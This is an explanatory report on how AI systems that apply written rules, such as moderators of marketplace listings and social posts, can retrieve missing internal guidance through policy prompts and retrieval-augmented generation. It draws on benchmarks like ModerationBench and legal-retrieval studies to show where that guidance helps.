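# Retrieving policy guidance when an AI system does not know the rule

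## What an AI system may be missing when it applies a rule

Many organisations now use AI systems to apply written rules to individual cases. A platform may use one to decide whether a post or a sales listing can stay up, a benefits agency may use one to help judge claims, and a company may use one to check contracts against its standards. Most of these systems rest on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it is given (the prompt). The simplest set-up puts the organisation's written policy into the prompt, a practice named in the title of *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). But staff usually also rely on detailed guidelines, lists, answers to frequent questions and records of earlier decisions, and the system may have none of these. Retrieving policy guidance means searching for that material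 when a case comes in and giving it to the model before it decides, and how much this helps depends on what the system was missing.

### An invented case: tubing for an insulin pump

Suppose a marketplace's public policy bans "prescription medical devices", and a seller lists tubing for an insulin pump. An AI moderator receives the policy and the listing, and must allow the listing or remove it.

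An AI system may have a clear rule but lack a fact about the case, such as whether a particular model of pump needs a prescription. Even complete guidance on how to read the policy would not supply this *missing fact*, so someone has to ask the seller or check the product. Checking can involve a separate search. For example, eBay's Australian policy on medical devices bars any device without a valid number in the national register of therapeutic goods, and a moderator can consult that register for facts about the product.

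Now suppose that the pump does need one, but the system does not know whether the ban covers parts. An entry in the marketplace's internal FAQ for moderators extends the ban to parts that work only with a banned device, but the system has never received the FAQ. This is a *rule-knowledge gap*, meaning that the answer is in an authoritative text the system does not have. Looking up guidance fixes this kind of gap. If the entry is in its prompt and the tubing fits only the pump, the system can remove the listing and give the right reason.

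In other cases, no such entry exists. The moderators have all the facts and have read everything the marketplace ever issued, but they still disagree about whether a length of plastic tubing is a "device". This is a *contested meaning*. More searching will not settle it, so somebody with authority over the policy has to decide.

Real companies sort their errors in a roughly similar way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews enforcement problems every week and chooses a fix that suits the cause. If the public standards do not cover a type of harmful content, staff work with outside experts to rewrite the policy. If the rule against slurs is sound but the list of slurs is incomplete, they correct the internal documentation and train the reviewers. If the software cannot read an image and its caption together, they invest in better software, since a longer list of slurs would not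 fix that problem.

### Why the system does not have the text

The guidance is often private, so no model could have learned it from public text. Human reviewers can lack it too. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, an imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and called for discussion of his solitary confinement. Facebook listed both the man and the party as dangerous, and two human reviewers judged the post to be support for them. But internal guidance from 2017 allowed users to discuss the conditions in which such people are held. According to *Öcalan’s isolation*, a 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, Facebook failed to carry this guidance over to a new review system in 2018, and nobody noticed for three years. A copy survived in a training annex, where reviewers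 could hardly find it. Facebook came across the text only while preparing its defence, and then restored the post. It could not work out how many other posts it had removed because the guidance was missing. Facebook considered the case easy once it had the guidance, though the Board held that the post should have stayed up even without it.

Other guidance is too recent for a model to have learned in training. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call language models "static snapshots of knowledge" because what they learned in training stops at a certain date. Organisations keep changing their guidance after that date. Palla and colleagues, who work at the audio platform Spotify, describe guidelines that staff revise whenever a new type of content or an awkward borderline case turns up.

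Some rules are too detailed to remember or to work out from principle. eBay's Australian policy bans nebulizers (machines that turn liquid medicine into mist) and their accessories. It also bans the breathing machines people use for sleep apnoea, but it allows accessories for those. A moderator who knew the rule for one device and applied it to the other would get the accessories wrong.

Staff also know things that nobody ever wrote down. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on constructing a customer-service system from a business's handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and call transcripts. Some tasks omit a set of requirements from the records, so the agent can learn them only by questioning a simulated client. The agents asked the client almost nothing. Systems built by the best agent passed 23.9% of the evaluation conversations, against 82.2% for a reference built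 by experts, though shallow reading of the records and poor design choices also account for part of that gap. Strictly speaking, an unwritten rule becomes a rule-knowledge gap only when somebody who knows the answer and has the authority to give it writes it down, because until then there is no text to retrieve.

A system with a gap of this kind tends to answer without hesitating. The best evidence comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which tested language models on multiple-choice questions that depended on a document's own definition of a term, once with the definition and once without. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks, but gives no hint that the word is narrower than usual. When asked whether the distributor must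 report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

For a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 44% of the questions about familiar words with a changed meaning, against 15% for words used in their normal sense. GPT-6-astra, a stronger model, missed 36.5% and 4%. The DeepSeek model gave the same wrong answer in all ten repeat trials to 93 of the 229 questions it first got wrong. Its stated confidence was no use for detecting errors on the redefined words, where a wrong answer drew lower confidence than a right one only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

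Supplying the definition from the source raised that model's accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to explain the term from its own knowledge first raised it only to 71%, because the explanations made nearly as many answers wrong (79) as they corrected (86). Supplying definitions helped much less with real commercial contracts, where accuracy rose from 79% to 84% and about half of the original errors remained. The contract figures are rough, since language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and some of the keys lacked support in the source. The invented vocabulary is the cleaner test because it isolates the case where a model could follow a rule but does not have it.

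### Layers of guidance and who controls them

The texts that decide a case come in layers. The top layer is the *policy text*, the published or official statement of the rule, such as a statute or a platform's community standards. The next is *internal guidance*, the guidelines, FAQs and procedures that staff follow when applying the policy. *Past rulings* are earlier cases stored with their outcome and often the reason for it. Palla and colleagues describe a finer division on platforms, from platform-wide rules to policies for a single product to instructions for the people who label content.

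An AI system that has only the statute may lack the standards needed to apply it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such standards often appear only in an agency's internal guides, and gives an example from material shared by Colorado's labour department. A worker in Colorado who quits after a pay cut can claim unemployment benefits only if, among other things, the cut was "unreasonable". Under the state's adjudication guide, the adjudicator is to consider whether the employer cut one person's pay or everyone's, the state of the economy and of the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted the change. The loss of overtime pay does not count as unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it.

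Different people have authority over each layer. A legislature writes the statute, and the agency that administers it writes the guide. On a platform, policy experts have traditionally written the rules, and separate engineering teams have turned them into working software. Under that arrangement, the engineers who run an AI moderator can change how well the system applies a rule but not what the rule means. The authority of a past ruling varies most. American courts must generally follow earlier rulings (*stare decisis*). The Oversight Board's decision on a post binds the company, but the company only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations, not follow them.

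The layers can also conflict. The Oversight Board's 2026 ruling *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety* concerned two videos, one of which showed a man touching himself through his clothes on a Brazilian bus. The person who posted it wanted to draw attention to harassment. The public policy's rationale recognised the importance of survivors being able to share their experiences, but the internal guidance required reviewers to remove the video even if the poster meant to condemn the behaviour. Reviewers who followed their instructions exactly therefore reached a result that the Board, and eventually Meta, considered wrong. A system that retrieves only one layer would not detect the conflict.

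### Looking up guidance: retrieval-augmented generation

The usual way to supply a missing text is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which used Wikipedia as the collection.

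1. A program splits every text in the collection into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. For present-day systems van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), with some overlap, so that a rule and its exception do not land on opposite sides of a cut.
2. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Its training pushes texts about similar things towards similar lists.
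3. When a case comes in, the query gets an embedding too, and the program looks for the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. The program copies those passages into the prompt, next to the question, and the language model answers from them.

A simplified example of the third step shows what "closest" means. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. The query about insulin-pump tubing is represented as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the FAQ entry on parts as (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and a passage about refunds as (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). One common measure of closeness, which Lewis and colleagues used, multiplies the numbers position by position and adds the results. The FAQ entry scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94 and the refund passage scores 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the FAQ entry goes into the prompt. This method can match texts that share no words, but it doesn't check whether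 a passage is authoritative or still in force.

Retrieval is attractive for rules because the collection of texts sits outside the model. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the stored texts with newer ones, without retraining it. If a marketplace edits its FAQ in the morning, its human or AI moderators can be working from the new entry by the afternoon.

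Embedding search is only the simplest version of retrieval. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer's *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared it with plain text matching on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Text matching generally gave more accurate answers, though the software around the model also affected accuracy a good deal. A system can also search in several steps. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a general move towards agents that do this, and van Duijn and colleagues explain how such an agent judges what it has found, rewrites its query and searches again.

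A model may still answer when its search fails. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a general-knowledge question, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using what it had learned in training. But a private FAQ would not be in the training data, so the model falls back on how words are ordinarily used, which seems to have caused the errors in Wu and Xiao's experiments.

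Retrieval also doesn't supply the facts of the case. In Afane and colleagues' account, the collection yields a set of requirements *R*, the file yields a set of facts *F*, and a decision has to wait as long as some requirement in *R* lacks support in *F*. RAG supplies only *R*. They gave four leading AI platforms the Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance through RAG, then withheld facts that the law made decisive. On those cases the platforms were right only 15% of the time on average, because they mostly ruled for or against the claimant when the correct response was that more facts were needed. Guidance can also show that a fact is missing. Once the marketplace's system has the FAQ entry, the decision depends on whether the tubing fits any other equipment, which had no apparent relevance before.

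### How a contested meaning becomes a gap

Whether a hard question is a gap or a contested meaning depends less on the wording of the rule than on which authoritative texts exist. American law specifies when a part like the tubing counts as a device. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, which defines terms for federal food and drug law, extends "device" to "any component, part, or accessory" that meets the rest of the definition, such as being intended for the treatment of disease. A system that applied the statute without that definition would have a rule-knowledge gap. The invented marketplace uses the same word and faces the same question about the tubing, but it has not adopted the statute's definition, so its moderators can read the section and still disagree about what their own policy means.

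An organisation can therefore turn a dispute about a rule's meaning into a gap in the system's knowledge by issuing an answer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how government agencies narrow vague statutes through regulations, advisory opinions and interpretive guidance. A rule such as "minimize harm" is similarly vague, since reasonable readers may take harm to be physical only or may include damage to feelings and reputation. eBay did the same as these agencies on a small scale on 15 September 2025, when it updated its Australian policy to clarify that sellers may not list foetal dopplers (handheld monitors for a baby's heartbeat) "and their parts". A moderator who might previously have argued about whether the policy covered a loose doppler probe could then look up the answer.

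Once an open question has been answered, the new text still has to reach every system that applies the rule. A system that hasn't received it is now missing an answer that exists. The same gap can appear when existing guidance is lost. In the Öcalan case, Facebook had settled the point in 2017 but then lost the text, which left its reviewers to judge for themselves what "support" meant.

The system cannot tell the two conditions apart by reasoning over its prompt. If the moderator has only the public policy and the listing, its prompt is the same whether or not the company has an FAQ entry on parts. To call a meaning contested, somebody has to know that the search covered every text with authority over the question, and then show by a further test that competent readers disagree.

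An issued answer also contains words that somebody will have to interpret. Meta's rule on sexual exploitation allows posts that show unwanted touching in order to raise awareness, provided there is no "sensational context", but the Oversight Board pointed out in its ruling on the bus videos that the policy never defines the phrase. The marketplace's FAQ would present the same problem if a seller's tubing had a standard connector and could, with a cheap adapter, also fit a pump that needs no prescription.

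## Putting the written policy in the prompt

If an organisation's guidance is short enough, the organisation can put all of it in the prompt for every case, so the AI system doesn't have to search for the relevant part. This method, called *policy-as-prompt*, is spreading in content moderation, where for years the software that enforced a policy never received its text.

### From labelled examples to written instructions

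In the older method, as Palla and colleagues describe it, policy experts write guidelines, and human annotators follow them to label many posts as violating or permitted. A program called a classifier then trains on the labelled posts until its answers come close to the annotators', and the platform runs it on new posts. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the violating posts have in common. To enforce its rule on parts, the marketplace with the insulin-pump tubing would have to collect listings for many kinds of parts, pay moderators to label them, and hope that the classifier learned to distinguish parts that fit only a banned device from parts that also fit other equipment.

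Under policy-as-prompt, the marketplace writes the rule into the prompt, adds the listing, and asks a language model for a decision. It can then change the rule by editing the text. With the older method, it would need new labels and a retrained classifier, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old posts is often impractical. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that uses this approach. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

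The organisation loses two benefits when it gives up labelled data. Annotators sometimes misread a guideline, but their individual mistakes tend to average out across thousands of labels, an effect that Palla and colleagues call "statistical smoothing". If one moderator in ten misunderstood the rule on parts, the classifier would still learn mostly from the other nine. But if the model misreads an unclear sentence in the prompt, the error can recur in every listing that the sentence affects. Annotators also used to discover unclear wording early, by trying out the guidelines on hypothetical and borderline cases. An organisation that stops labelling still needs some cases with known answers to check whether the model reads the prompt as intended.

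OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. Classifiers also use less computing power, so OpenAI runs small, fast ones first to pick out content that might be a problem, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

### How wording and layout affect the answers

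To see how much the wording matters, Palla and colleagues used 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists on a music platform. The platform's moderators helped label them, and the published results cover six categories: hate, harm, self-harm, sexual content, jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's restrictions) and not violating. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, received a description of each category and had to choose one for each request.

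The researchers rewrote the descriptions in five styles while keeping the meaning almost the same: one with altered punctuation, one with headings and bullet points, one concise, one wordy, and one in plain language for human annotators. Over five runs of each, the version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate on average and the wordy one the least. The version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and the concise one 78.97%, a difference well within chance, but the two led to different answers on some of the same requests. Switching from plain text to a format such as XML or JSON also changed accuracy. An editor who only means to tidy up a policy can therefore change the outcome for particular users without noticeably changing average accuracy.

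Larger models were less sensitive to style, but style still affected them. Among the most capable models in the study, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the plain-language version than with the bullet points, although the two versions had nearly the same average accuracy.

A second test varied how much the policy covered. It began with a one-line description of each category and added detail in steps. For hate, the first version mentioned only incitement to violence or hatred against people with certain characteristics, and later versions added dehumanising statements, slurs and praise for hate groups. Average accuracy rose as the descriptions grew, though more in some categories than in others. The wordy version in the first test had only restated the same rules at greater length, so the improvement in the second probably came from the added rules and examples rather than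 the extra length.

### What a usable policy prompt contains

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download and run, take a policy and a piece of content and return a decision with reasons. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends a prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the dividing line. For the invented marketplace, a shortened version might look like this:

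```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the listing breaks this policy. Return 1 (violates),
0 (permitted) or ESCALATE, and the number of the rule you applied.

DEFINITIONS
Prescription medical device: a device that buyers can lawfully
obtain only with a prescription.

VIOLATES
Rule 1. Prescription medical devices.
Rule 2. Parts that work only with such a device.

PERMITTED
Rule 3. Parts that also fit equipment outside the ban.

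EXAMPLES
"Tubing for prescription insulin pump, fits no other device": 1, rule 2
"Silicone tubing, 2 metres, for aquariums or pumps": 0, rule 3
```

Rule 2 comes from the marketplace's internal FAQ. Someone with only the public policy could write the instructions and rule 1, but would have to guess at rules 2 and 3 and both examples.

The guide advises policy writers to specify the exact answer format and repeat that instruction near the end. The answer can be a single digit, a category or a short justification that cites rule numbers. OpenAI recommends the justification for difficult content because the model reasons more carefully when it has to give one. Policy writers should avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence if two conflict, and tell the model when to pass a case to a person.

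Definitions matter most where a word has a special meaning in the policy. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) drew on their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta to warn that if a hate-speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, a model will often leave some out, such as those defined by gender, or include groups that nobody meant to protect, such as hobbyists. Wu and Xiao found something similar with their invented vocabulary, where models without the local definition fell back on the ordinary one. Willner and Chakrabarti recommended defining every key term and listing exclusions as well as inclusions under each category. They admitted that the resulting documents are laborious to write and so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

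OpenAI reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing, though the models can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. It suggests compressing each category of a long policy to between 300 and 600 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored just 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on an internal OpenAI test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy in the prompt.

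These models appear to have no newer version. In August 2026 the download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, still offered the two original sizes. OpenAI did add a set of ready-made policy prompts in March 2026, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### ModerationBench: how much the details help

Real policies are much longer than 600 tokens. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides the policies of four platforms into three parts and counts the words in each. The label definitions name the kinds of content to look for, the rationale gives the principles behind the rules, and the enforcement details specify what each label covers and what is exempt.

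| Platform | Total words | Enforcement details | Rationale | Label definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's policy is about 35,000 tokens long, and about four-fifths of it is enforcement details. The token count assumes the usual rate of about four tokens to three words.

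To find out which parts help a model, the researchers built ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. It contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post, and a third settled most of the disagreements. They judged as unsafe 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

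Twelve general-purpose models that read text and images then judged the posts using four versions of Bluesky's policy: the label definitions alone, the definitions with the rationale, the definitions with the details, and all three together. The main measure was *F1*, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of flagged posts that are violations) and *recall* (the share of violations that the system flags). A low value of either one pulls F1 down.

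On random posts, the enforcement details helped every model. They raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. The rationale helped less, and adding it to the details made some models flag slightly more posts than they did with the details alone.

The policy's wording suggests why models flagged too much without the details. Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The details exclude crude language that is an exaggeration or a figure of speech and not an attack on a person or group. A model given only the definition might flag someone for swearing at a broken printer, while a model also given the details would be less likely to.

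Most answers did not depend on the version of the policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the two best open models, gave the same verdict on 95% and 96% of random posts whichever version they received. But only about 27 in 1,000 ordinary posts are violations, so even 15 fewer false accusations per 1,000 posts would be a large improvement.

The next table gives results on the random posts. The first three columns of figures are for models given the full policy, and the last is for models given examples of past decisions instead.

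| System | Precision | Recall | F1 with full policy | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | – |

Gemini's F1 of 0.60 is almost three times that of Bluesky's deployed system, which combines automatic labelling with human moderators. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but missed 88% of the violations. With so few unsafe posts, a handful of different answers would noticeably change any of these scores. The lookalike posts give firmer evidence that the models can find violations Bluesky missed, because about 350 of them were unsafe. The four leading models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the lookalike posts.

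Supplying the policy helped some kinds of model more than others. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4, the general model it came from, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a small safety model designed to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral applied the policy badly even when they had its text, so retrieval would not fix their errors.

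Specialised training can work better than prompting alone. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They report that it matched or beat much larger models across seven types of harm.

### Rules compared with examples

A platform can also show a model earlier decisions and let it work out the standard from them. Majumdar and colleagues tested this by giving the models ten examples for each of nine harm labels, ten safe posts and the short label definitions, but no rationale or details. They chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

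Typical examples worked best for most models. Gemini scored 0.59 with them, against 0.60 with the full written policy, although the Qwen models did worse with them than with rules. Surprisingly, the examples most similar to the post worked worst. Across ten models, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones. In many of the extra errors, the models called a safe post rude. The researchers suspect that the models were matching superficial features, such as particular words, instead of judging whether the content met the definition.

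Examples were also slower and more expensive to use than the full written policy, partly because many contained images. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long per post. The cost for all 4,000 posts rose from about $41 to $113 with Gemini and from about $63 to $2,001 with GPT-5.6-terra. Examples are therefore hard to justify as a replacement on a platform that already has detailed written rules.

The examples were Bluesky's own decisions, so they reflected whatever unpublished rules its moderators follow. The scores could not show this advantage because they measured agreement with the researchers' labels. A system can also use rules and examples together. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on other moderation datasets, and one of the two models generally chose the correct rule more often when it received past decisions as well as the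 rules.

### Which rules the models cite

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's full policy into 177 rules. They asked four of the models to quote the policy text that supported each decision on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Each model left about half of the rules uncited, from 46.9% for Gemini to 50.3% for Gemma 4.

The result suggests that a typical case depends on a small part of the policy, but the uncited half may still be useful. Many of the uncited rules belong to the rationale, which also covers matters such as copyright and impersonation, whereas the sample consisted of posts with labels for things like nudity, threats and self-harm. The models also chose their quotations after deciding, so the quotations may differ from what influenced the decisions.

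The models did not always cite the same part of the policy. The rank correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited each rule was 0.82 for posts they labelled the same and 0.58 for posts they labelled differently. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Although both models had both relevant rules in their prompts, Gemma 4 labelled the post a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe and cited the exception for vigorous political debate.

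Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. They also often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The public policy and the rules that staff follow

Such cases may not be contested meanings, because Majumdar and colleagues did not have every authoritative text. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules. For the six labels that Bluesky applies automatically, the researchers used documentation from Hive, which supplies its image classifier, and had a language model turn it into policy points. For the three labels that human moderators assign (rude, intolerance and threat), they had only some phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

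These three labels also caused most of the disagreements when the researchers first labelled the posts. If Bluesky's moderators have an internal rule on jokes about political violence, for example, some of those disagreements arose because the researchers didn't know the rule, not because the meaning was contested.

The substitution also means that the improvement in F1 shows that detailed rules help, but not how much Bluesky's own rules would help. Detailed rules can be useful even if they come from elsewhere. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy from a short description of the subject. Models that used its drafts made better decisions than models given bare definitions or labelled examples. But a drafted rule has no authority on a platform that has settled the point differently,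 and a model that follows it there will make the wrong decision.

Large platforms usually have more exact rules than the ones they publish. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that most frontline reviewers are not allowed to use discretion, so policy teams write "black and white codes" for them and keep adding nuances and edge cases. Some rules are numerical thresholds. Bluesky's software applies the self-harm label to an image when Hive's classifier scores it 0.96 or higher, a threshold that appears in the published code but not in the community guidelines. OpenAI notes that its teen-safety prompts do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

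An organisation that copies only its public policy into a prompt has probably left out much of the internal guidance its staff use to decide cases. It has to supply that guidance too, and if it is too long or scattered to fit in one prompt, the system needs a way to search for the passages that apply to each case.

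## Finding the passages that govern a case

A system whose guidance doesn't fit in one prompt has to find the *governing passages* for each case. These are all the passages needed to decide the case correctly, including definitions, exceptions and cross-references. The system describes the case, turns the description into a query, searches, follows references from the passages it finds, and checks whether the set is complete. A mistake at any step can leave it with a rule-knowledge gap even though the missing text is in its collection.

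In the insulin-pump case, the seller wrote "tubing", but the FAQ entry that decides the case uses only the word "parts", so a first keyword search for "tubing" misses it. An embedding search may connect the two words, but it may also rank the entry below other passages about insulin pumps, such as one on shipping their batteries.

### From the facts of a case to a query

Facts are usually easier to look up than rules because a factual question and its answer tend to share words. Someone who asks when a bridge opened will probably find a sentence with the bridge's name and the word "opened". A rule has to cover cases its author never saw, so it uses general categories.

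Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, measured this difference by scoring how closely each question's wording matched its correct passage. The average score was 0.26 and 0.27 for two sets of general-knowledge questions, but 0.07 for American bar exam questions and 0.09 for state housing law questions. The first ten results of a keyword search contained 40% of the correct passages for one of the general-knowledge sets and 5% for the bar exam set, even though the general-knowledge collection was three times as large.

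The wording of a question can affect whether a search finds the right rule. In *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) wrote 25 questions about American public benefits in two versions, one in official terms and one in everyday language. A person might type "my heat is about to get shut off", for example, while the rule refers to the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program. A keyword search returned a correct rule in its top five results for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. Adding a short handwritten list that translated everyday terms into official ones raised the 11 to 20. Sapru wrote both the list and the questions, so the improvement would probably be smaller with real users. The study tested only methods that match words, and embedding search may narrow the gap.

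The marketplace could keep a similar list that adds "part" and "accessory" to any query containing "tubing", "cartridge" or "sensor". It could also have a language model rewrite each query. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on 283 Greek bar-exam questions, searching 6,308 articles of law. In one case, a pharmacist refuses life-saving medicine to a heart patient over a personal dispute, and a bystander hits the pharmacist and gives the patient the medicine. The relevant articles concern attempted homicide by omission and the defence of a third person, but none of those terms appear in the story. The exam also asks several questions about each story, so some facts are irrelevant to a given question.

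The researchers had a model rewrite each query to drop irrelevant facts and state the issue in legal language. This raised the share of relevant articles that keyword search found in its first 100 results from 36% to 60%. The share reached 67% when the model could read the results and write a new query, for up to ten rounds. Rewriting helped embedding search less, raising one embedding model's share from 67% to 73%. The best embedding model found 77% without rewriting.

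A rewritten query is useful only if it identifies the legal issue. Zheng and colleagues found that paraphrasing the bar-exam questions did not improve the search and sometimes made it slightly worse. They had more success when they had a model identify the legal issue and suggest rules that might address it, then added that text to the query. The share of correct passages in the top ten rose by about 6 percentage points for keyword search and 9 for one embedding model, though the strongest embedding model they tested did not improve. For the tubing, changing the seller's words to "flexible hose for an insulin pump" brings the query no closer to the FAQ entry, but asking "Does a ban on a device cover parts that work only with it?" brings it much closer.

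A model that rewrites a query can also misidentify the issue or drop an important detail. The legal research system in *LawCompass* (2026) therefore searches with both the original query and the rewritten one. It then sorts the results by legal authority, which similarity scores don't measure.

### A small test with drone regulations

The wording of a question can affect both the search and the answer. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, built an assistant for European drone rules and asked it about the same passages in three ways. When a question used the passage's own terms, the search always ranked the correct passage first. When they used synonyms, the correct passage came first 75% of the time and was always in the top five. When they reworded the whole question, it also came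 first 75% of the time, but otherwise it was not in the top ten.

They also checked whether the retrieved text supported each sentence of the answers. No answer to the original questions contained an unsupported claim, but 25% did when the questions were reworded with synonyms, and 25% did when the questions were recast. The share of fully supported answers fell from 50% to 25% with synonyms but stayed at 50% for the recast questions.

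The researchers report using five passages and 15 questions in the test, but every retrieval percentage for a single wording is a multiple of 25, which fits four passages better. A drop of 25 points therefore probably reflects one question. The test illustrates how rewording can weaken retrieval and grounding, but it is much too small to show how often that happens.

### Passages that look relevant but do not govern

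A search can also return a passage that closely resembles the case but does not govern it. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 362 documents for clauses in particular non-disclosure agreements. More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document, because such agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates. For instance, a question about one company's agreement returned the heading of another's.

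The researchers then added a summary of about 150 characters to every passage to identify its source document. Across four kinds of legal document, this roughly halved the share of passages from the wrong source. More detailed summaries designed with legal experts worked no better overall.

When an organisation has rules for several countries, a search can return rules for the wrong one. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports that questions about one country's AI policy sometimes retrieved another country's documents because the regulatory language was similar. If each passage is labelled with the place where it applies, the system can exclude passages for other places before ranking the rest. Zheng and colleagues did this for housing law by searching only the relevant state's statutes.

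Even the correct document contains passages that don't govern the case. For *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026), a dataset of judgments from the EU's highest court, legal experts marked paragraphs as not relevant if, for example, they only set out a party's argument or the facts of the dispute. A paragraph that sets out a party's argument may match a query very well even though the court rejected that argument.

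### Rules spread across several documents

Often no single passage is enough. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied how to determine whether a company counted as a small or medium enterprise under Korean law on a given date. The answer requires at least five provisions, spread over a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the addenda at the end of amending laws. For example, a company with revenue above the ceilings introduced in 2015 could still qualify in March 2017, because an addendum from 2014 let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The main text of the statute doesn't mention this exception.

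Bae wrote the rules as a computer program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed. Adding that one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A system that retrieved only the definition and the ceilings would have been wrong about many of these companies, even though the text it retrieved was relevant and authoritative.

In other cases, the passage with the answer makes sense only alongside another one. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the police shall be reimbursed for their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) covers officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. The reimbursement rule answers the question of who gets reimbursed when this happens, but it mentions neither training nor fault.

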